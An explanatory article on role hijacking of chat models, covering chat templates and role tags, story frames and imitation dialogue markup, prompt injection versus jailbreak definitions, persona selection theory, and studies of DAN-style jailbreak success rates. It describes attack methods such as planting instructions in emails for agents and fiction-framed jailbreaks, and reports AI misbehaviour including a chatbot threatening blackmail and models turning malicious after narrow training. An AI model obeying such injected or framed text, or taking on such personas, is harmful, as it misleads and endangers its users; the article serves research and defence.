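# Role hijacking of language models through story frames, speaker labels and dialogue formatting

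## What is role hijacking, and what does a chat model see?

Role hijacking is the manipulation of an AI chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with text that misleads it about its part in a conversation. The text may set up a story in which the model plays a character, or it may present a stranger's words as the user's. Security researchers care about the technique because chat models increasingly work as agents, programs that read email, browse the web and act on a person's behalf. An agent that mistakes a stranger's instructions for the user's may send a payment or leak a file.

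The weakness arises because the model receives a conversation as one long string of text, not as the separate speech bubbles people see in a chat window. It has to infer from that string alone which character it is playing and who said what.

### One stream of text

A language model processes text as tokens, short chunks that are often a word or part of a word, and predicts which token comes next. Developers first train a base model on a huge body of writing, which teaches it only to make these predictions. They then use post-training to turn it into a helpful assistant with rules of conduct. Post-training changes what the model tends to write, but the model still works by predicting the next token. In *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, Hugging Face calls it the critical insight about chat models that they continue a sequence of tokens, just as models without chat training do.

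A person asks a chat model which is bigger, the moon or the sun, and the model answers that the sun is. The person then asks how far away it is. On the screen, these messages appear as three bubbles, and it is clear who wrote each one.

The model receives something closer to one continuous sequence of text. It contains the question about the moon and the sun, the answer, and the question about distance, each between a marker that opens a user or assistant message and a marker that closes it. The sequence ends with a marker that opens another assistant message, with nothing after it. This final marker makes the model reply. Hugging Face warns that without it, some models may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

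The software that builds this string follows a chat template, a fixed format for joining a list of messages into one stream. Role tags in the stream mark the source of each message. System messages hold standing instructions, usually from the product's developer. User messages come from the person typing, and assistant messages are the model's replies. Many models also have a reasoning role for the work they do before replying, and agents have a tool role for what comes back when they run a search or open a web page. Formats differ considerably between models. Hugging Face shows two chat models built on the same base model that use different tags, and notes that the wrong tags would make either one perform drastically worse.

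Users cannot type a real role tag, because templates build the tags around special tokens, which are reserved symbols that only the software can insert. If a user types the characters that spell out a special token, the model receives several ordinary tokens instead. A model could therefore reliably identify the source of any passage by looking back to the nearest special token and reading the role name beside it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, could do this with only two layers. Large models may not learn to do it, however, because nothing in ordinary training forces them to.

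Even under a genuine assistant tag, the text may not be the model's own. Hugging Face describes how a developer can write the opening words of an assistant message and have the model continue from there. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) make the more general point in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* that, apart from what training has stored in it, the model has no record of the conversation except the string. If someone deletes an exchange from the string, the model continues as if it never took place.

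Tags also determine how much authority a message has. Under the instruction hierarchy, system instructions outrank the user's, and tool output has no authority, so a model should use a web page as information but not follow instructions in it. Wallace and colleagues set out the idea in 2024, and developers now train models to follow it. OpenAI's current version is the Chain of Command, part of its public Model Spec on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level, which settles conflicts between OpenAI, developers and users. The company updated the chain in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

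### From typed labels to tags

This system developed in stages. When OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in 2020, it often didn't answer a bare question, because it simply continued the text. Ye and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for one plus one and gets back a question about two plus two. Users got around this by typing the exchange as a script, with a speaker label (a plain-text name identifying who is talking) before the question and a second label, with nothing after it, where the answer should go. The model had been trained on plenty of dialogue, so it filled in the missing line.

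In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, took this technique much further. They placed a 4,600-word prompt before the conversation, containing 14 fictional dialogues that showed the behaviour they wanted. Two of the researchers wrote the dialogues ad hoc, without tuning them against any test. None of the dialogues showed the AI refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway, which Askell and colleagues attributed to the "personality" the prompt supplied. Speaker labels marked the turns, as tags do now, and a model signalled the end of its reply by writing the label for the human's next line.

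Askell and colleagues also found a way to keep the prompt's effect without the prompt, which they called context distillation. Write C for the sample dialogues and X for the text that follows. A model given the prompt assigns each continuation the probability P(X|C), and a model without it assigns P(X). They trained a model to match P(X|C) without being shown C, by reducing the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between its predictions and P(X|C). In this line of work at least, the helpful AI assistant began as a character in fictional dialogues, and this training built the effect of those 4,600 words into the model itself.

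From the end of 2022, ChatGPT's software inserted speaker labels as tags, so users no longer wrote them. When OpenAI opened the model to outside developers in March 2023, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* described the change as a move from unstructured text to a sequence of messages with metadata, though the model still received tokens underneath. OpenAI's notes on the format, called Chat Markup Language, survive in a copy that edwardzjl (2023) posted as *openai's chat markup language*. In them, OpenAI warned that developers who wrote a conversation as one raw string would let users insert their own markers, much as in SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Proper tags would mark where each piece of text came from, which OpenAI saw as a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve injections".

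That was optimistic. In October 2026 Edelman and colleagues were still getting leading models to take tool output for the user's words.

According to Ye and colleagues, the tool role began as a place for the results of simple function calls and became the channel through which agents receive everything from outside. The reasoning role gave models a private scratchpad. Developers added each role to meet an immediate need, and the same few role tags now have to mark how far to trust a passage, whether it might be hostile, how polished the writing should be, and what sort of character the model has been so far.

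### Two inferences and three devices

The plain-text conventions that came before the tags never went away. Models still learn from scripts, stories and forum threads, and anyone can still type one. Role hijacking borrows from them in three ways:

- A story frame is text announcing that what follows is a fiction, a simulation or a game.
- An assigned character gives the model a part to play, often with speaker labels so that the reply comes out as that character's lines.
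- Imitation dialogue markup is ordinary text made to resemble role tags or message headings, so that a passage seems to begin a new message from someone else.

None of these is harmful in itself. Novelists and teachers use story frames all the time, and a persona can change a model's style without making its answer wrong. In one of Hugging Face's examples, the system message asks for a chatbot in the style of a pirate. When a user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the model replies in pirate dialect that the answer is none, because helicopters are flying machines.

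The pirate example changes the persona, the character a model plays in its replies. OpenAI wrote in its *Model Spec* (2024) that language models can continue any text, but that its chat models are "only designed to play one participant", the assistant. This default persona is usually capitalized, as the Assistant. According to one theory, the persona selection model, post-training selects this character from the many a base model can play. If so, a story frame or an assigned character is an attempt to have a different one selected. The attempt can succeed even when the model correctly attributes every word of the request to the user.

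The other inference is about who is speaking. Suppose an agent opens a web page to summarise it, and one line of the page, phrased as a user might phrase it, asks for the summary in French. If the agent switches to French because it has treated that line as the user's, it has misjudged the line's role. Its persona hasn't changed, and it is still acting as the polite, obliging Assistant.

These are different failures, and evidence about one does not apply to the other. A model that resists odd characters may still mistake a web page for its user. Edelman and colleagues make the same distinction in terms of the instruction hierarchy. A made-up scenario is meant to make the model ignore or forget the hierarchy, whereas impersonating a user exploits it. The model obeys the rule that users outrank web pages but applies it to a false user, so even a model that follows its rules perfectly could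 be fooled.

A single device can affect more than one inference, though. A speaker label can name the character the model should play next, as in a play script, and it can also attribute the passage after it to a particular writer. Imitation markup can do both at once. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) mentions attacks in which a user's message mimics earlier assistant replies so that the model seems to have already complied. This misrepresents who is speaking, and it may also shift the model's character, because a model's past replies help to set its future persona.

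A model's behaviour alone often doesn't reveal which inference went wrong. Ye and colleagues note that when researchers move an instruction from one role to another and the output stays the same, the model may have misjudged the source, or it may have judged it correctly and disregarded the hierarchy. They built role probes to separate these cases. The probes are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to identify which role it assigns to a piece of text.

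### Why the name varies

Terms in this area are used inconsistently, partly because "role" means the source of a message to engineers and a part in a play to everyone else. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, use "role hijacking" for attempts to use hypothetical framing to give the model a new persona or the user new privileges. They classify it as a kind of prompt injection. Yet they also say that jailbreaks typically work through role-play and assigned personas, and they exclude jailbreaks other than role hijacking from their study as a lesser threat, so similar techniques end up in different categories.

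Other taxonomies draw the boundary elsewhere. *SoK* (2026), a catalogue of prompt injection techniques, includes stories, scripts and role-play dialogue. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) classes much the same material as jailbreaks, in a family called impersonation attacks and fictional scenarios, and notes that earlier authors had named similar groups "cognitive hacking", "pretending" and "virtualization". That paper uses "impersonation" to mean the model impersonating a character, whereas Edelman and colleagues use it to mean the attacker impersonating the user.

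Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, has long objected to the broad usage. Willison (2024) complained that people say prompt injection when they mean jailbreaking. He defines prompt injection as attacking an application by joining untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as trying to subvert the safety filters built into the model (definitions reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, had always thought of jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection until a conversation on X changed his mind.

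Ye and colleagues define prompt injection as low-privilege text taking on the authority of a higher role. They treat jailbreaking in a chat as a broader category, and count only the jailbreaks that impersonate a more trusted role as injections. Willison's definition is close to this, but the two differ when a user types an imitation system message to a model that has no developer prompt. Ye and colleagues would call that prompt injection because the user's text imitates a higher role, but Willison would not, because there is no trusted text to combine with the user's text.

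Definition by rank has the clear advantage of following the two inferences. Prompt injection, in this sense, is an attack on the model's judgement of who is speaking. A jailbreak is any prompt that gets a model to break its own rules of conduct, and a story frame can do that without affecting the model's judgement of who is speaking. Two newer terms also concern that judgement. Ye and colleagues use "role confusion" to mean a model's internal treatment of text as if it came from a role other than its true one. Edelman and colleagues use "role spoofing" to mean an attack that uses role confusion to impersonate a trusted role, usually the user.

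The choice of definition affects what the published numbers mean. Ahmed and colleagues report that their defence cut the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, from 71.4% to 11.3%. These figures average over attacks that assign new personas, override instructions, extract system prompts or use poisoned documents. The average may be a fair summary of their defence, but it doesn't measure how often a model treats text from a web page as a message from its user.

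### Typed by the user or planted in a document

Injection attacks also differ in how the attacker's text reaches the model. In direct injection, the attacker is the user typing into the chat, and the party at risk is normally the developer whose rules the attacker wants to get around. In indirect injection, the attacker plants text in something the model will read later, such as a web page, an email or a product review, and the victim is more often the user. Edelman and colleagues give the example of an email with instructions for the agent reading it to wire money to a stranger's account. Ahmed and colleagues stress that indirect injection can reach more people, because a single poisoned document in a chatbot's knowledge base can affect every user whose question retrieves it, and that a filter checking only what users type will miss it.

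The route also determines how much an attacker can gain from a false identity. Users are already allowed to give instructions, so a user gains authority only by passing off text as the system message or the model's own reasoning. Text on a web page starts with no authority, so an attacker gains a lot by passing it off as the user's. That may be all the attacker needs, since users can ask an agent to send messages, move files and spend money.

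Story frames and assigned characters mostly arrive by the direct route, while false speakers mostly arrive by the indirect one. But a user can also type imitation markup into a chat window, and a web page can contain a story.

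## Why would habits learned from forums, fiction and games make a model follow a frame?

A base model learns to predict documents that often come with no note of their type or author, so it has to infer both from the text so far.

After the line "I don't think that's right," a forum thread probably continues with a reason, in the poster's style, while the next line of a play script probably begins with another character's name. In a persona game, where people on a message board each write as a character, the next post should stay in character, so someone who has spent forty posts as a ship's cook will answer a question about the weather as a ship's cook. A model that missed these differences would predict badly. Training corrects bad predictions, so the model learns to use headings, speaker labels and opening announcements as clues to the text below them.

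The theory behind role hijacking is that a chat model keeps these habits after post-training. If so, a story frame works because a story usually followed similar text in the training data.

### Inferring the author

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated the basic idea with an imaginary encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including statements that contradict each other. Each article has a single author, who writes only what they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network to predict them, without labels showing who wrote each article.

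Of the articles the network then wrote, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the rest only with an O-type author, which is close to the real mix. A simple classifier identified the author's type 98% of the time from the network's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time. The network's data had no bylines, so it had inferred the author's type from the content alone, and its writing depended on that inference.

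Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One neuron came to track whether a reviewer was pleased, well enough to classify film reviews as positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Setting that neuron to its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

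Larger models can also do this for characters inside a text. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story made Pat a physicist, the model had Pat predict that both would fall at the same rate. When the story said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat expect the ball to land first, then explained the mistake. The inference was far from reliable, though. The same model wrote a narrator who never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, but whose mother always made it for her as a child.

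### From simulators to the Assistant

In September 2022 a pseudonymous writer, janus, published "Simulators" on the forum LessWrong. The essay distinguished the model, which it called a simulator, from the characters in the model's output, which it called simulacra. A simulator can produce a liar or a saint without being either, as a novelist can.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applied this to chatbots. It described a chatbot as a base model with a hidden preamble that introduces a helpful AI, much like the sample dialogues Askell and colleagues used as a prompt. The most likely continuation is whatever that character would say next. But the preamble is short and the conversation keeps growing, so what the user types can extend the character or overwrite it. A user can therefore, deliberately or not, lead the chatbot into a role its designers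 never intended.

The characters a model can play come from its training data, which Shanahan and colleagues describe as full of novels, screenplays, biographies and interview transcripts. In their view, Microsoft's Bing chatbot was following familiar plots about rejected lovers and rogue machines when it told users in February 2023 that it was in love with them, or threatened them with blackmail. They also argue that a jailbreak shows that the model can produce a disagreeable character, but doesn't expose its true voice, because it has none.

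"Role play with large language models" compares the model to an improviser, because it never commits to one character in advance. In a game of twenty questions, a chatbot that has agreed to think of an object has not picked one. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and if the player regenerates the final reveal, it may name a different object that fits just as well. The model's character is also not fixed, and each new line of conversation rules out some possibilities.

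Shanahan and colleagues limited their account to base models and called the effect of post-training "unclear". That is a large gap, since nearly everyone who uses a chatbot uses a post-trained one.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all at Anthropic, tried to fill this gap in *The Persona Selection Model*. They present the theory as a name for ideas that others had already discussed. According to the theory, a base model learns many personas from the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training data. Post-training then acts as evidence about one of them, the Assistant. Each training example makes some versions of the Assistant more plausible (helpful, honest) and others less so (rude, manipulative).

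Training still leaves a range of possible Assistants, which the text of a conversation can narrow or shift further. Marks and colleagues use this to explain many-shot jailbreaks, which fill the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The examples give the model overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything. A story frame would work the same way, as evidence about who will speak next.

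### The arithmetic of a frame

The theory has a simple mathematical form. The probability of the next words is a sum over all the characters who might produce them:

P(words | context) = Σ P(character | context) × P(words | character, context)

The first factor is how likely each character is given the context, and the second is how likely that character would be to produce those words. *PICLe* (2024), a method for getting models to express a chosen persona, uses a version of this sum and traces it to earlier work by Wolf and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues. *R$^2$A* (2026) calls the two factors persona selection and persona realization. It uses them to describe behaviour, which doesn't require the network to contain a separate module for each.

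The formula alone has no empirical content, because anyone can write such a sum for any model and any list of characters. The theory further claims that the base model learned these characters from its training data, and that the first factor changes with the context roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds between two characters are the old odds multiplied by how much likelier the new evidence is under one than under the other.

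In an invented example, a model can play only two characters, the Assistant and a stage pirate. At the start of a conversation, the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the Assistant. Then a script heading appears that is 500 times more likely in a pirate play than in an ordinary chat with the Assistant. The odds become 99 to 500, so the probability of the Assistant falls to 99/599, or about 17%. If the pirate opens with "Ahoy" in 60% of replies and the Assistant does in 0.1%, the chance of an "Ahoy" rises from about 0.7% to about 50%.

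This illustrates the idea and measures nothing. Every number in it is made up, and nobody knows the real ones for any chat model.

If the theory is right, post-training could help in two ways. It could raise the starting odds that the Assistant is the one speaking. At 99,999 to 1, the same heading would still leave a 99.5% probability that it is the Assistant. Post-training could also make the heading weaker evidence. If it includes plenty of users who ask the Assistant for pirate scripts, then script headings often appear in conversations with the Assistant, and they no longer suggest that someone else is about to speak.

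*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes a test for this kind of gradual shift in real models, which measured the probability a model gave to each token of text written in character. Under an ordinary prompt, the model gave the first few tokens a much lower probability than it did under a prompt that had already set up the character. This gap shrank over the next several dozen tokens. The paper suggests that the model was moving its belief from the Assistant to the character, but calls this Bayesian reading speculative. That caution is justified, since the gap would probably shrink in a similar way if the model had merely picked up the character's vocabulary.

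In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), researchers gave a chat-trained model lists of first-person statements, each list from a single persona, and asked it for another statement. They measured how closely the model's internal state matched the typical state for each persona, using weights that add up to 1. By the end of the lists, the correct persona had an average weight of 0.96. This is better evidence that the model keeps track of the persona itself. The researchers could not directly check whether the weight moved at the speed Bayes' rule requires, because a real model's starting odds are unknown.

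### The evidence for persona selection

Marks and colleagues draw much of their evidence from cases where training had unexpected side effects. For example, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming tasks, and it began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world. On the persona account, the model has learned what sort of character gives such answers. A person who slips security holes into someone else's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more plausible.

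The same account explains why explicitly asking for insecure code in the training prompts keeps the model from turning broadly malicious, even when the answers stay the same. Writing bad code on request is just following instructions. This is the training evidence most relevant to story frames, because the framing of a request changed what an identical answer implied about the character giving it.

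A model that learned to use archaic names for birds started answering unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and put the number of US states at 38. Another learned to respond like the good Terminator of the second film, but behaved like the evil one when told that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film. Models can also learn to act as a character from descriptions alone. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of it doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German.

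The behavioural evidence is anecdotal, but it includes things an AI system has no obvious reason to write unless it is drawing on people or stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a mention of a secret goal, it continued with making paperclips, a common goal of runaway AIs in stories. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged that particular goal, and it is hard to explain without the training text.

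A third kind of evidence comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers can break down a model's activations, the numbers that represent the text it is processing, into features that each respond to something recognisable. Wang and colleagues studied versions of GPT-4o that had turned malicious after narrow training and found that the feature that controlled the change most strongly was also active on quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Chen and colleagues found directions in a model's activations for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, and showed that both training and prompts could push a model along them. Lu and colleagues found that a direction for the Assistant, the Assistant Axis, already exists in base models.

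Later work is mostly consistent with this. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), researchers extracted trait directions early in a base model's training and could still use them to steer the finished chat model, which means changing its activations rather than the text. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) describes classifiers that detected emotion from a base model's activations as well as from a chat model's, which its researchers present as direct support for the persona selection model.

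I would put less weight on that result than they do.

A chat model that had nothing to do with characters would still need a concept of anger to discuss angry people, and it would presumably inherit that concept from the base model. The steering result is stronger evidence, because the inherited direction changed the chat model's behavior.

The studies differ on what post-training does to these inherited traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* describes it as making them stronger or weaker. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) found that after training, a model could be easier to sway with personas in general but harder to sway with one specific trait, although the effects generally kept their direction. If that holds for story frames, a developer can't assume that training that weakens one character's influence on a model will also weaken another's.

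Marks and colleagues caution that features a chat model inherits from its base model may be easier for researchers to recognise than features it learns later. If so, all the interpretability evidence is skewed towards inherited features, and the theory will look better supported than it is.

### Where the account runs into trouble

Some behaviour doesn't resemble any character. Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself. Some near-gibberish strings can also make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, though they don't seem to imply anything about a personality.

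Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence complicates the theory but think the theory still holds. They argue that the model is still trying to portray the Assistant but does it badly, much as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write a scientist who gets it wrong. They suggest that the gibberish strings distort the portrayal by exploiting bugs in the model.

That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because human-like oddities count as evidence for it and all others are treated as errors of execution. If a meaningless string can get past a model's rules without suggesting a new character, then a story frame might sometimes do so too, for instance because it is long or unusual. A successful attack that uses a pirate story therefore doesn't prove that the model took on the pirate's role.

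Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour the Assistant explains. One extreme view is that the model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. The opposite view is that the model is like an operating system, with no goals, and the Assistant is a program running on it. An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between personas, which could serve some purpose that no single persona has. They also consider that the model may be simulating a whole story, in which a sincere Assistant becomes corrupted because the plot is heading that way.

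Their own tests rule out the simplest version, in which a chat model is still purely a predictor. They wrote a user message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 either a harmless dice problem or a request for help with mass poisoning, depending on a coin flip, and stopped the message just before the result. When the model continued the message, it gave the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many variants, the base model typically split about evenly, which shows that the Assistant's preferences affected the chat model's output even when it was writing the user's words.

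A model's habit of guessing what kind of document it is in survives post-training. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a programming notebook and filled in the rest of the file instead of writing the poem. But when researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document of dangerous instructions, also without chat formatting, it changed the subject every time. An unfamiliar format can evidently stop a model from acting as the Assistant without removing all of its restraint.

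Critics have pointed out that most of this evidence came before the theory had a name. In the post's online discussion, one reader argued that the opposite results would have fitted the theory equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if the model had stayed benign after training, the theory's defenders could have said it predicted that. A co-author replied that the code in the experiment was too blatant to pass for ordinary carelessness, and that the relevant comparison is with the same model before training, which cancels out how common malice is in general. The reader conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away. The reply is persuasive about the insecure code, but it is still fair to ask for predictions made in advance.

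*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) sets out one such prediction. If post-training only selects and refines a persona, researchers should be able to understand much of a chat model's behaviour by questioning its base model, or all of it in the theory's strongest form. The paper's test case is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated training data.

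Other objections are about future models. Another participant in the discussion expected heavy training on long tasks to distort the Assistant until it no longer resembled anyone in the training data. Marks and colleagues accept that this could happen, but they had not noticed the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that a human-like persona would not become a superintelligence with the values humans would converge on. That is a reason to doubt personas as a long-term safety plan, but it has little bearing on whether a script heading can influence a chat model today.

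### Do forums, fiction and games deserve the blame?

Evidence that chat models draw on characters from their training data does not establish that forum threads, fiction and persona games taught them to follow a frame. Researchers use all three as examples much more often than they test their effect.

The evidence is strongest for fiction. The paperclips and the Terminator both come from stories, and in the Terminator experiment a single detail of the setting was enough to make the model switch character. But Betley and colleagues had first trained that model to play the part, so the result doesn't show that a frame alone would have the same effect on an ordinary chat model.

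The link to games is much weaker. Templeton and colleagues found that features related to chatbots, such as Amazon's Alexa and computer-controlled video game characters, are often active when a model is talking to a user. This suggests that the model represents the Assistant partly as that kind of character. It doesn't show whether logs of people playing persona games taught the model to obey the rules of a new game.

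The case for forums rests almost entirely on argument. Marks and colleagues point out that predicting a forum discussion requires simulating the participants, with their goals and writing styles. This is surely right, but they describe no experiment that traces a chat model's behaviour back to forum text. Forums also offer a plausible explanation of role confusion, though it too is an inference. A model that had learned from thousands of inconsistently formatted threads might well identify writers by their style, as Andreas's network had to without bylines, and pay little attention to the labels.

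The surest way to settle the question is to change the training data and observe how the model changes. Tice and colleagues did this in 2026 with descriptions of AI behaviour. According to Marks and colleagues, the assistant behaved worse after post-training when more accounts of badly behaved AIs were added to the pre-training data, and better when more accounts of well-behaved ones were added. Pre-training text can therefore affect the character a model has after post-training.

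*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) shows that training data can affect a model's behaviour indirectly. Researchers added material about a desired persona to the training data from the start. At the end of pre-training, their model scored 52.1% on a test of following the intended principles, against 49.3% for a model trained on ordinary data, a gap small enough to be chance. On a separate measure of misaligned behaviour, it was consistently better, by an average of 3.9 points. Most of the difference between the models appeared only after post-training that drew out the persona.

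Both experiments varied what the models read about how an AI should or does behave, but neither removed forum threads, play scripts or game logs to test whether story frames then had less effect. That test would be hard to do well, because those sources also supply much of the dialogue from which a model learns to hold a conversation. A model trained without them might ignore a frame simply because it was worse at following any conversation.

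## What do story frames and assigned characters do to a chat model?

The oldest evidence about story frames comes from ordinary users, who began trading prompts that gave ChatGPT a new character soon after its release in November 2022. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in open datasets, between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, according to the tags and labels on each platform. The paper is named after DAN, a character that supposedly had no rules, which the earliest of these prompts asked ChatGPT to play.

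### The public record

Shen and colleagues grouped the 1,405 prompts by similar wording and found 131 families of near-copies, which they call communities. Only 11 had nine or more prompts. Of these, the DAN family was the earliest and most widespread. Its prompts turned ChatGPT into another character and repeatedly stated that the character had no rules. Other large families used a fictional world, a pair of characters who disagreed, or answers told as a story. Many prompts combined a character with other techniques, such as a false claim of special privileges.

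When the researchers mapped all the prompts by meaning, most of the jailbreaks were close to ordinary prompts about games, players and stories. People often ask a chatbot to play a character for fun, and a filter based only on a prompt's subject would have trouble distinguishing those requests from jailbreaks.

The large families of jailbreak prompts circulated for an average of 208 days and the small ones for 42. The DAN family first appeared on 8 January 2023 and stopped spreading in October, possibly because OpenAI had patched the model against it. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. Most of the accounts that shared jailbreaks belonged to amateurs. Of the 803 accounts, 632 shared only once, although 28 kept refining their jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

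To measure success, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They put every question to six models five times with each of 55 jailbreak prompts, five from each large family. They also asked every question without a jailbreak. A reply counted as a success only if it answered the question, so a general description of the topic did not count.

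GPT-3.5 answered 68.5% of the questions with a jailbreak prompt, but it also answered 41.0% without one, so the comparison with plain questions matters. For legal opinions and financial advice, the rate without a jailbreak was already about 80%. On political lobbying, the jailbreaks lowered the rate from 96.7% to 89.6%. Their effect was much clearer where the model normally refused. For questions about illegal activity, the rate rose from 5.3% to 51.7%.

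The researchers then repeated the test on later versions of GPT-3.5:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

Shen and colleagues suspected that the drop in the last row came from an undisclosed safeguard OpenAI had added against the jailbreak prompts themselves. The model probably had not learned to resist taking on a character, since the rate without a jailbreak hardly moved, and the November version refused even to add one and one when the sum came with a jailbreak prompt that no longer worked. Simple rewording brought the average success rate back up to as much as 38.8%, which also fits their explanation.

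### What has changed since 2023

Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *PrompTrend*, ran a similar test with 198 prompts that online communities shared between January and May 2025. They tried each prompt in 71 altered forms on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2.0% of attempts succeeded outright, with rates from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

The fall from 68.5% to 2.0% may overstate the improvement, because the two figures measure different things. The later one averages over all the altered forms, and some of those alterations may have spoiled prompts that would have worked as written. It also leaves out the 44.9% of replies that Gasmi and colleagues classed as neutral, meaning that the model partly complied or gave an ambiguous answer. Progress also varied between developers, with OpenAI's newer models resisting better than its older ones and the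 Claude 4 models doing worse than earlier Claude models.

Other evidence suggests that public jailbreaks have become less effective. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that assistants' replies had become significantly less toxic over time, even though users' attempts stayed about the same.

Expert attackers seem to rely less on characters than the hobbyists of 2023 did. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked the safeguards on deployed models. Nineteen used ciphers to disguise the text, and role-play was one of several techniques among the other nine. A similar collection from 2023 would have included many DAN prompts. However, the researchers chose the 28 for variety, so the counts don't show how often attackers use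 each technique.

Characters and stories are still the obvious thing for less experienced attackers to try. *Guarding the Guardrails* sorts jailbreaks into seven families. One covers characters and fiction, along with requests presented in a harmless-seeming context. The other six are persuasion, false claims of privilege, overloading the model with distractions, disguising the text, giving the model conflicting goals, and planting misleading material earlier in the conversation.

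Researchers labelled 1,364 conversations in which 48 master's students tried to break a small Italian model, Minerva-7B. The students used character-and-fiction techniques in 51% of the conversations, far more often than most other types. These attempts succeeded 15.1% of the time, compared with 6.4% when students simply asked. That comparison overstates the effect of the techniques, because most conversations combined several types and the success rate across all conversations was only slightly lower, at 13.6%. Persona prompts may be popular more because they are easy to write than because they work well.

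All of these studies judge the model by its replies, which can't show whether it had taken on the character.

### Locating the Assistant among 275 characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the character inside three open models, whose activations anyone can inspect: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training sets.

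The researchers began with a list of 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and ghost. For each role, they wrote five system prompts with the help of another AI model and combined each prompt with 240 questions, producing 1,200 responses per role. The questions invited different answers from different personalities. For example, the researchers asked how the model views people who take credit for others' work. They also collected 1,200 responses in which the model either had no role or was told to answer as itself.

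A second AI model then judged whether each response played the role fully, partly (the model still called itself an AI but showed some of the character's traits) or not at all. The researchers discarded the responses that failed. For each remaining role, they averaged the model's activations at a middle layer of the network over all the words of its responses, keeping full and partial performances separate. Each resulting list of numbers is called a role vector. Averaging over so many different questions should cancel out most of the responses' subject matter and leave what they had in common, the character.

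The next step was principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which a set of points varies most. If the points were people's heights and weights, the first direction would probably run from small people to large ones. Here each point was a character. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation between characters, which is few for activations with thousands of dimensions.

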